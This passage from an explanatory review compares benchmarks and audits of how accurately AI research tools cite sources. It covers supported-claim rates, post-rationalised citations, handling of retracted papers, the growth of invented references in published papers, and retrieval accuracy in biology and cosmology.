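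More searching may also be worthwhile despite a lower score. A report in which 58 of 100 claims are supported contains far more useful information than one in which 8 of 10 are, although the reader has to find 42 unsupported claims instead of 2.

### Why DeepResearch Bench found higher scores

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained much higher scores with a similar method in *DeepResearch Bench*. They tested 16 systems in April and May 2025 on 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. Rao and colleagues later counted invented addresses in reports from the same benchmark.

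Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted each statement from a report with the web address cited for it, and merged statements that took the same fact from the same page. Software then fetched the text of each page, and Gemini decided whether it gave enough evidence for the statement. The share of statements that passed, called "citation accuracy", was 90% for Perplexity's deep research system, 84% for Grok's, 81% for Google's and 78% for OpenAI's. Of the other 12 systems, all models with ordinary web search, nine scored between 79% and 94%, and three Perplexity models scored 39%, 49% and 74%.

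Errors by the judge don't explain these high scores. On 100 pairs that people had also labelled, Gemini agreed with them on 96% of the supported statements and 92% of the unsupported ones. If p is the true share of supported statements, the judge should report

0.96p + 0.08(1 − p)

A reported score of 78% then corresponds to a true share of about 80%. The check was small, but it would have to be badly wrong for the true share to be as low as the levels in *Cited but Not Verified*.

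Counting missing evidence as a failure doesn't explain the gap either. Du and colleagues used only two labels, so they also failed statements that the page didn't mention.

The choice of statements is a more likely cause. Du and colleagues had a language model pick out statements and their cited sources, and it may have skipped introductory sentences and comments that the program Onweller and colleagues used would have included. The standards may also have differed, since "enough evidence" for a statement can be a looser test than support for every number and date in it. And if the PwC fact check used only the first 5,000 characters of a page, that alone could account for much of the difference.

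The two studies may also have averaged their results differently. Du and colleagues calculated a score for each task and then averaged those scores. Suppose one report has four claims, all supported, and another has 96, half of them supported. The average score is 75%, but only 52% of all the claims are supported. If longer reports are less accurate, averaging by task gives a higher figure than counting all the claims together. Onweller and colleagues don't state which method they used.

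Du and colleagues don't explain how they scored pages that failed to load. Rao and colleagues found that 18.5% of the addresses from Google's deep research system didn't open, and 18.6% of that system's statements failed Du and colleagues' test. If an unopened page counted as giving no support, broken and invented addresses could account for most of Google's failures. If such pages were left out, the failures came from pages that exist. The similar percentages may also be a coincidence, since one is a share of addresses and the other a share of statements, and some pages may have disappeared between the two tests.

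The studies also used different models and partly different questions. Du and colleagues tested mostly commercial search products, while Onweller and colleagues ran models in their own research agent. The lower scores in 2026 therefore don't show that models became worse at citing. To find out how much of the gap comes from the methods, someone would have to apply both to the same reports.

### Citation scores that measure something else

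*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, reports "citation quality" scores between 42.1% and 64.6%. These look comparable to the fact-check scores, but they don't measure the share of supported claims. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each of 100 tasks, with an average of 39 criteria per task. About five of these concerned citations, mainly whether the report cited suitable primary sources. An LLM judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is

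(total weight of the criteria met) / (total of all positive weights)

The benchmark subtracts points for faults. If the positive criteria total 25 points and a report earns 15 but commits a fault worth −10, it scores 5/25, or 20%. The benchmark's description of its grading includes no step in which anyone opens the cited pages. A report could therefore score well by citing the right documents, even if it misreported their contents.

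The scores also depended heavily on the judge. The top system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top four systems kept the same order with all three judges, but two lower systems swapped places. The top two systems were both Perplexity's. Perplexity took the tasks from difficult requests to its own service, often ones where the user was unhappy with an answer, and had experts revise any criteria on which its system scored above 90%. That should have made the test harder for Perplexity, if anything, but a company's ranking of its own product still needs independent confirmation.

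A citation score can depend heavily on how it is defined, and a score near zero can mean that a report has few citations rather than many bad ones. In *DREAM* (2026), two openly available research systems scored 4.8 and 1.0 out of 100 for "citation integrity", mainly because they rarely linked their claims to specific sources. The first, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest factuality score of the three systems tested, at 58. Onweller and colleagues, who graded only claims with citations, gave the same underlying model 54%.

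### Medical answers checked by doctors

The medical evidence is older, but doctors have checked the automated grading behind it. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which uses language models to write medical questions and grade how well the cited sources support the answers. The researchers tested seven models on 800 questions, with about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

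Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers had at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the preprint of this work, reports that the automatic grading agreed with the consensus of three US-licensed physicians 88% of the time. That is better validation than Onweller and colleagues give for their judge, but the 88% isn't corrected for chance agreement, and disagreement on 12% of cases could move a figure of 30% by several points.

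In the preprint, GPT-4 with search did not invent web addresses, while only 40% to 70% of the addresses from models without search were valid. Yet nearly half of the answers from GPT-4 with search were not fully supported. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that 30% of that system's statements were unsupported, the same as the later figure for GPT-4o.

The two figures for GPT-4o also imply that its errors clustered. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time, but slightly over half of the answers were fully supported. Unless most answers contained only one or two statements, some must have had many unsupported statements and others none. Checking one or two claims in an answer may therefore help indicate whether the rest are supported.

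A source that supports a claim may still be unsuitable for a medical decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, lists a further test of whether the source is adequate for the person using it. For instance, a study of healthy young men might fully support a sentence about a drug's side effects but still be a poor guide for an elderly patient.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

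A citation can support a claim even if the model never used the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source was retrieved, supports the statement, and influenced what the model wrote. If the model answers from its training and then finds a document that agrees, they call the citation post-rationalised.

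Their example is a model asked for Germany's capital. A model that can answer without retrieval might write "Berlin" and cite a retrieved page that names Berlin as the capital. It might also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, even though that page doesn't support the claim.

A post-rationalised citation may be good enough for a reader who only wants to verify a sentence, since the source does support it. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how the system reached its answer. If a corrected paper replaces a flawed one in the ecologist's collection, a system that relies on its sources should change its answer, while one that answers from training may repeat the old claim and find another paper to cite for it. A model that generates its answer before looking for sources may also miss good evidence against it.

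Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to write answers with citations, on Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions answerable from Wikipedia. The model received five passages for each question and wrote a cited answer. The researchers then took a phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", usually two to four tokens long. They added the phrase alone to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage for the phrase, they took this as a sign of post-rationalisation, because a phrase without context is not evidence.

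The result depended on which passage they altered:

| Where the researchers added the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. That figure is the share of altered passages that the model cited, in the condition with the highest rate, not the share of ordinary citations that a model adds after the fact. The comparison worked only when the new answer contained the old phrase, which happened in 63% to 70% of cases. The ecologist's papers contain no planted phrases, so the experiment can't show how many of the ecologist's citations are post-rationalised.

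Even the 57% may overstate the problem. If a passage describes the tallest penguin and ends with the words "Emperor penguin", a careful reader might also take it as support for the answer. The random passages give a cleaner test, and the model cited them much less often. The prompt may also have encouraged the model to match citations to an answer it had already written, because it had the model write an answer without citations before writing one with them.

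The experiment shows that Command R+ sometimes cites a passage because it contains the right words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model could have taken the answer from the original passage and then cited the altered one as well. A more direct test would be to change the fact in the cited passage and check whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues proposed this test but didn't run it.

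They also acknowledge that their evidence comes from only one model and one set of questions. The answers were short facts, many of which the model probably knew already. The model would have less stored knowledge about a recent finding on bees, and a sentence containing a dose and a species would be harder to match to a passage by a few shared words.

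## Errors already in the literature being searched

An answer can match its source exactly and still be wrong. Suppose the ecologist's answer correctly cites a 2018 experiment in which imidacloprid halved honeybee foraging. The journal may have retracted the paper, which means withdrawing it from the scientific record, usually for serious mistakes or misconduct. A newer study may have superseded its estimate, or several better ones may have found no effect. The paper may also rely on background studies that a language model invented.

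### Missing negative results

A system can report conflicting studies only if somebody published them and the search returns them. Studies that find an effect are more likely to reach print than studies that find none. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that this bias will mislead AI systems that draw hypotheses from the literature, and measures it as

Δ = P(presented as successful) − P(true)

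where both probabilities apply to a hypothesis picked from the published papers. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present about 92% of their hypotheses as successful. A large project replicated only about 36% of 100 psychology studies, so Δ is roughly 0.92 − 0.36, or 0.56. Chauhan offers this as an order of magnitude. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, so the true gap could be smaller.

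Retrieval may widen the gap because a question such as "Do neonicotinoids reduce foraging?" resembles an abstract that announces a reduction more than one that describes a method and reports no effect, or omits the negative result. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that exercising self-control leaves people with less of it afterwards. A search that returns only the early literature will find many supportive experiments and reviews but miss the large multi-laboratory replication from 2016, which found little support for the theory.

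Chauhan suggests that retrieval, writing and automated evaluation could together multiply the bias by about 2.2. Chauhan assumed the three factors multiplied to get this figure (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2) and did not measure them in a working system, so the figure illustrates how modest biases could compound but is not evidence that they do.

### What models remember about retractions

Retracted papers are easier to study because a journal's notice settles their status. A model without search can recognise one only if it learned of the retraction in training. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three openly available models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The test favoured the models, because the papers had attracted wide public attention and journals had retracted them well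 before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of them, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. There were only 28 false alarms in almost 49,000 answers about valid papers.

In an earlier, less direct test, Thelwall (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, asked ChatGPT 30 times to assess each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had questioned. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. When asked about claims from such papers, ChatGPT affirmed them about two thirds of the time.

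Retraction Watch, a news site that also keeps a database of retractions, describes another experiment in which 21 chatbots had to pick out the retracted papers from 132 references. Many were by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. On average, the chatbots caught fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people named J. Boldt. The difference suggests that the author's reputation influenced which papers they flagged.

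### Tools that search

A tool with search can look up whether a paper has been retracted, so it should do better than one without. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, made up of the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

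| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper in overview or list, no warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

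None of the research tools (Consensus, ScienceOS and SciSpace) handled any paper correctly throughout. That measure is harsh, because a tool built to summarise papers may be unable to explain why a journal withdrew one. The last column better reflects a literature review. There the research tools failed in 20 of 45 cases and the general chatbots in 23 of 90, but Claude and Perplexity did no better than two of the research tools.

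A tool could also avoid failure in the last column by not finding the paper. Fifteen papers, 13 of them medical, are too few to rank the tools precisely. ChatGPT 5's score of 53%, for example, has a margin of error from about 30% to 75%. Hammer warns that paid or later versions may perform differently.

A June 2025 test by *MIT Technology Review*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found higher rates. The questions were based on 21 retracted papers, so those papers were likely to appear in the search results. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2's ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus has since added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, so its result may be out of date.

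A chatbot can cite few retracted papers and still be unreliable. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted papers in 74 answers and recognised the retraction in 46. Grok 3 drew on them in 69 and recognised it in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper but invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

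### Where the warning gets lost

Retracting a paper may not change its text, so a passage from the results section can keep the same wording and the same vector. The generator then has to receive the warning some other way, most simply through the word "RETRACTED", which many publishers add to the title. OpenScholar attaches the title to every passage, so its generator would receive the word, but only if the collection's copy of the record was made after the retraction.

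Tests by the librarian aarontay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, show how much a tool's handling of retracted papers depends on the text it retrieves. One of the two papers tested was a study of scientific mentorship whose retraction had caused wide debate. The other had been quietly withdrawn after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. Ai2's tool mentioned only the first retraction, probably because it had picked it up from other papers that discussed it. Undermind, another research tool, mentioned only the second. Its record for that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, while its record for the first did not.

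Other tools had the warning in their index but left it out of the answer. The search page of scite, for example, labelled the mentorship study as retracted, while scite's assistant summarised it without saying so. The deep research systems from OpenAI and Google caught the quiet retraction because they searched the open web and found a Retraction Watch post about it. Results were worse with uploaded files, where ChatGPT and Gemini both summarised a PDF with a large "RETRACTED" stamp across its pages and gave no warning. Two papers are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that labelling a paper as retracted in the search results doesn't ensure that the answer will mention the retraction.

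### Two audits of published references

Journals retract papers one at a time, usually after someone complains, and invented references have entered the literature much faster. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

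Their software searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for each cited title, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of references. A language model then set aside items that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a search of Google Scholar.

Some of the remaining unmatched references were real works that the databases lacked, or titles that the software had garbled. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and estimated the number of invented references from the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four sources would have gained 146,932 invented references in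 2025.

The estimate depends on ordinary error staying constant. If authors began citing more works that the databases don't cover, the excess would grow even if no references were invented. However, arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), as one would expect if language models were responsible. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound because they accepted any reference with a real title, even if its other details were wrong.

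The other audit covers only biomedicine and looks for individual invented references. Topaz and colleagues, whose test of 26 models appeared earlier, published it in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Topaz began the work after an AI tool inserted an invented source into one of Topaz's manuscripts. The team scanned 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, which contained 126 million structured references according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The results cover 97.1 million of these references.

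Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A reference had to pass a series of filters to count as genuine. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) explains that the team used AI to tell inventions from formatting differences, such as informally abbreviated titles. According to HealthDay, references counted as invented if they could not be found in any database.

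### Why the counts differ

The two audits' results differ by far more than their different coverage can explain. Papers in the PubMed Central sample that Zhao and colleagues used have about 51 references each, so an invention rate of 0.27% means roughly 14 invented references per 100 papers in August 2025. The *Lancet* audit found about 0.5 per 100 papers in the last quarter of that year.

The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, a limitation that *Practical Neurology* notes. PubMed assigns this number to each paper it lists, so a reference to an invented paper will usually lack one and be excluded. The audit includes such a reference only if it carries a number that is wrong or belongs to another paper. Topaz and colleagues also checked how many of the references they flagged were invented, but not how many invented references they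 missed. Their count is therefore best read as a minimum, and the larger figure as a statistical estimate that can't identify any particular reference as invented.

Neither audit shows how many invented references came from tools with retrieval, because a finished paper doesn't record whether its author used a chatbot without search, a deep research system or no AI at all. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may partly explain why the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The timing fits, but many other things about AI use changed in those months.

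### A retraction at PNAS

In one case the cause is known. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune structures in the ageing brain that it had published in September 2025. The journalists 李 and 梅 (2026) summarise the journal's notice in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"). The authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and didn't check the output. Most of the dozen or so papers the commentary cited could not be found in public databases. It also contained an AI-generated figure, which broke the journal's rules.

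The authors apparently started with identifiers for real papers. Looking up each number in PubMed would have returned the correct title and authors, so the task didn't require a language model. The invented references may therefore have replaced real ones that supported the text, but a reader can't tell which papers those were.

AI-generated material can spoil a paper in ways other than faulty references. Sokolov's *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* found that 23.6% of retractions in 2025 carried Retraction Watch's tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. The tag alone doesn't show that the content was false.

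### How an invented reference could become a search result

Once an invented reference is in a manuscript, it will probably stay there. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references in arXiv submissions get past the moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the apparently invented references had survived peer review and editing. 李 and 梅 report that when the *Lancet* audit appeared, journals had neither retracted nor corrected 98.4% of the affected papers.

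A developer can't solve this by leaving a few bad papers out of the collection, because most of the growth is in papers with only a small share of unmatched references. Choosing papers by journal wouldn't help much either. Invented references were rarest in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and most common in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

Citation databases then process the reference lists. When Google Scholar doesn't hold a listed work, it can create an entry from the reference alone. This is useful for old books, but an invented paper can also gain an entry this way, and anyone who looks up its title will then find a match. An invented paper may also list convincing authors. Where Zhao and colleagues could link the names in invented references to real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable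 real references.

The entry could even mislead an audit. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing a work with that title, so a fabricated reference that enough papers had cited would have passed.

A RAG system that takes references from such a database could present the entry to a scientist as a real paper. OpenScholar is better protected, since it cites only passages it has retrieved and the entry has no text. But it might retrieve a passage from a genuine paper that cites an invented 2019 study for the claim that imidacloprid halves foraging. Its answer would repeat the claim and cite the genuine paper. Every reference in the answer would exist, and the cited passage would support the claim, even though nobody did the experiment.

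Researchers have observed only the early part of this chain. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in the share of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as citations from other papers. Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that other papers already cite some of the invented references found in the *Lancet* audit. A repeated reference does not necessarily mean that one author copied from another, because a model can give two people the same invented title.

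The later steps have been predicted but not shown. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn invented references from the open-access papers in their training data. Chauhan expects AI-written papers to make the literature's bias worse each time they re-enter the collection. Both cite experiments in which models trained on their own output lost the rarer parts of the original data, but those experiments didn't involve searching the literature. A more direct test would be to ask literature tools about the subjects of the invented titles that the *Lancet* audit identified, and count how often the titles or the claims attached to them appear in the answers.

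## Accuracy of complete systems in different sciences

The number of these errors that reach a finished answer depends on the system, the subject and, to a surprising degree, the test. On a set of 105 cosmology questions, complete systems scored from 17% to 91%. In some medical tests, retrieval made the answers worse.

### Literature reviews

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on ScholarQABench, a benchmark of 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, biomedicine, neuroscience and physics. Answering each question requires information from several papers.

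Most of the questions have no reference answer. For 2,759 of them, all in biomedicine and neuroscience, the researchers could check whether an answer's citations supported it but not whether the answer was right. Another 100 questions, in computer science, come with a list of points that a good answer should include. The last 108 cover computer science, biomedicine and physics, and have full answers written by experts. The comparison of OpenScholar's correctness with that of rival search systems rests on the 100 computer science questions alone:

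| System | Correctness, computer science | Citation F1, computer science | Citation F1, biomedicine | Citation F1, neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with basic retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 52.5 | 45.9 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
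| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

On correctness, OpenScholar 8B scored 6.1 points higher than GPT-4o without search and 5.5 points higher than PaperQA2. Nature Asia's Japanese press release gives the same margins for the published version. The preprint's abstract gives 5% and 7%, which don't match the preprint's table. PaperQA2's citations were about as good as OpenScholar 8B's in computer science and neuroscience, and better in biomedicine. PaperQA2 may have been at a disadvantage, because Asai and colleagues could not give it the paywalled papers that its developers use.

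A lead of five or six points is small for this kind of grading. When two experts separately listed the important points for the same ten questions, scores based on their lists had a correlation of only about 0.6, excluding marks for general qualities. The experts could also revise their lists after seeing answers from four AI services, including GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro. Asai and colleagues add that the lists often included background that wasn't strictly necessary, which language models are good at supplying.

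Sixteen experts compared the systems' answers with human ones on the 108 questions that had full written answers. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers had written the human answers, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. The experts preferred OpenScholar 8B's answer 51% of the time and the human one 37%. When OpenScholar used GPT-4o as its generator, they preferred its answer 70% of the time and the human one 23%. GPT-4o without search won only 32% of its comparisons.

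OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, so the judges may have been rewarding length. To test this, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten its OpenScholar answers to 50 of the questions. The shortened answers averaged 333 words, close to the human average. The judges preferred the shortened answer or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the result, though the researchers don't report how many of the 75% were wins rather than ties.

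These preferences don't measure accuracy, because the judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, which isn't enough time to read the cited papers. Of 59 written explanations the researchers analysed, 29% mentioned coverage as a reason for the choice and only 9% mentioned citations. The judges' ratings of the human answers also seem to have depended on which system's answers they were compared with. The judges rated about 84% of the human answers useful in the comparison with plain GPT-4o, but only about 58% in the comparison with OpenScholar's GPT-4o version. Experts evidently like a full, well-organised answer, and a factual error might not have changed their minds. Nature Asia reports the researchers' warning that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis.

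Newer models cite more accurately. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a tool from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory that lets an agent search Europe PMC, a large open archive of life-science papers, in ordinary language. The researchers first gave GLM-5, a model with about 700 billion parameters, a plain keyword search of OpenScholar's own collection. Its citation F1 was 67.0 in biomedicine and 68.5 in neuroscience, higher than every system in the table. With the Librarian as its search tool, GLM-5 reached 73.8 and 79.4. Even with the simple search, the stronger generator did better than an older one using OpenScholar's specially trained retriever and reranker. The test measured citations, not whether the answers were more correct.

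A stronger model can also make claims that the papers it was given don't support. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the text of ten papers for each of 47 scientific questions. Some of the papers were irrelevant, but about 90% of the papers GPT-5.5 cited, and all of those Claude cited, were ones the test's organisers considered relevant. Yet an LLM judge found support anywhere in the ten papers for only 56% of GPT-5.5's claims and 55% of Claude's. When the judge looked only at the papers each answer cited, the figures were 42% and 53%. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model working from selected passages, scored 74% on both measures.

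Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two leading models answered mainly from their training. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody compared its labels with human ones. The prompts also asked the models to synthesise the papers without telling them to use only information from the papers. The unsupported claims may well have been true, since both models covered more of the expected key points than Gemma did. The most informative answers may therefore also be the hardest for a scientist to trace to a source.

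### Biology

Each multiple-choice question in LitQA2 asks for a detail that ideally appears in only one paper, and one option is that there isn't enough information to answer. Skarlinski and colleagues compared PaperQA2 with nine people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in biology or a related science. The participants had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned more for correct answers.

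Out of every 100 questions, PaperQA2 answered about 66 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declined 22. The people answered about 68 correctly and 24 incorrectly, and declined 8. The two were therefore about equally accurate overall. The paper's claim of superhuman performance on this test is based only on the questions each answered, of which PaperQA2 got 85% right and the people 74%. This is still a real advantage. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, PaperQA2 would score 54 and the people 44.

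The team had used LitQA2 to develop PaperQA2, so they wrote 101 new questions after most of the engineering was finished. PaperQA2's accuracy on these did not differ significantly from its accuracy on the original 147. *AstaBench* (2025) reports that Ai2's search agent PaperFinder obtained very similar results on LitQA2 without being tuned for it, which is some further evidence that tuning was not essential.

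PaperQA2 also did well at writing summaries. Skarlinski and colleagues used it to write 240 articles about human genes. Experts then graded statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing which were which. The cited source did not support 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. About half of PaperQA2's failures were reasoning errors, and most of the rest were citations to the wrong source. Wikipedia is a less demanding comparison than a published review, but many scientists use it.

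Finding disagreements in the literature was harder. In 93 biology papers, PaperQA2 flagged an average of 2.3 claims per paper as contradicting other work, and experts agreed with 70% of these.

*EMBL AI Librarian* reports newer LitQA2 results. The researchers removed the answer options, which makes guessing much harder, and kept only the 91 questions whose source paper is available in full on Europe PMC. GPT-4o judged the answers.

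| System | Answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without search | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with the Librarian | 95.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 84.6% | 40.3% | 34.1% |

Without search, GPT-5.4 answered every question and got more than four fifths of them wrong. Search made it about four times as accurate. The Librarian got about eight more questions right than ordinary web search did, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenScholar 8B scored low mostly because its generator is much smaller, and perhaps also because its design suits broad questions better than narrow ones.

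*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced LitQA3, the successor to LitQA2, as part of a suite of more than 1,900 biology tasks. LitQA3 has 168 questions, all of which require a written answer. In their tests, web search and other tools substantially helped models find facts in papers, patents and clinical trials, but the models still had trouble with figures, databases and supplementary files, which come in many formats.

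*BioMedArena* (2026) measured this divide. Without the researchers' toolkit, six Gemini and Claude models averaged between 75% and 93% on questions about papers, patents and trials, and adding it improved their scores only modestly. On questions about tables, databases and supplementary files, the models scored 10–25% without the toolkit and 50–65% with it. On questions about figures, they reached only about 26% even with the toolkit.

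PaperQA3, the successor to PaperQA2, tries to solve this by reading the figures. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza et al., 2026) reports that it is 15% to 45% more accurate than PaperQA2 on parts of LABBench2, and that its high-effort version scored highest overall, ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro. Edison Scientific sells access to PaperQA3 and also wrote LABBench2, so an independent test would be useful. White and colleagues also warn that web search can inflate scores, because people have posted and discussed many benchmark questions online.

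A system that is good at one biological task can be poor at another. *EMBL AI Librarian* includes a test in which systems label 419 claims about interactions between proteins and other molecules as supported, refuted or uncertain. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, OpenScholar matched the experts' labels on 43% of the claims. ProClaim, an agent designed for checking claims, matched them on 75% with its own search and 80% when it used the Librarian to search instead.

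### Cosmology

In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery in Astrophysics*, Xu, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) tested nine systems to choose a retrieval system for an automated research project. Cosmologists wrote 105 questions and answers based on five well-known papers, on subjects such as the expansion rate of the universe and the results of the Planck satellite. A cosmologist then marked each of the systems' 945 answers correct or incorrect.

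| System | Generator | Correct out of 105 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI file search, better version | GPT-4.1 | 96 | 91.4% |
| OpenAI file search, other version | GPT-4.1 | 94 | 89.5% |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 86.7% |
| OpenAI embeddings with Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 85.7% |
| Gemini embeddings with Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 84.8% |
| PaperQA2 | GPT-4.1 | 86 | 81.9% |
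| PaperQA2, modified | GPT-4.1 | 77 | 73.3% |
| Perplexity with web search | Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18 | 17.1% |
| Gemini without retrieval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 16.2% |

The best system answered 96 of 105 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 95% for its accuracy. It beat the runner-up by two questions, far too few to show that it is more accurate. The two systems differed only in that one used the original PDFs and the other used text from a character-recognition program, so this choice made no detectable difference here.

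PaperQA2's interval is about 73% to 88%, which overlaps the best system's. Its ten-question deficit is borderline statistically significant. If the deficit is real, the generator can't be the cause, because both systems used GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues suspect that PaperQA2's summaries lose specific facts before the generator receives them. OpenAI's search also combines keywords with vectors and reranks the results, while PaperQA2 searched by meaning alone in this test.

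The low scores at the bottom of the table partly reflect the instructions. Xu and colleagues limited Gemini to two sentences and Perplexity to three, and an answer that omitted a core concept counted as wrong. The modified PaperQA2, which had a similar limit and received fewer passages, answered nine fewer questions correctly than the ordinary version. These limits can hardly explain a 70-point gap, so retrieval must have helped Gemini a great deal. But the researchers go too far in concluding that unfiltered web search is insufficient for expert questions. They tested one product from 2025, and GPT-5.4 with web search later answered 70% of the LitQA2 questions.

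The test was easy in other ways. Many questions gave the system a strong hint by naming the paper that held the answer, which a cosmologist using such a system would rarely know in advance. The system also had to choose among only five papers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and expect performance to drop in a collection of thousands.

Bolliet, who co-led the study, was the only marker. The paper does not mention hiding from Bolliet which system wrote each answer. A second marker would have shown how much the results depend on one expert's judgment.

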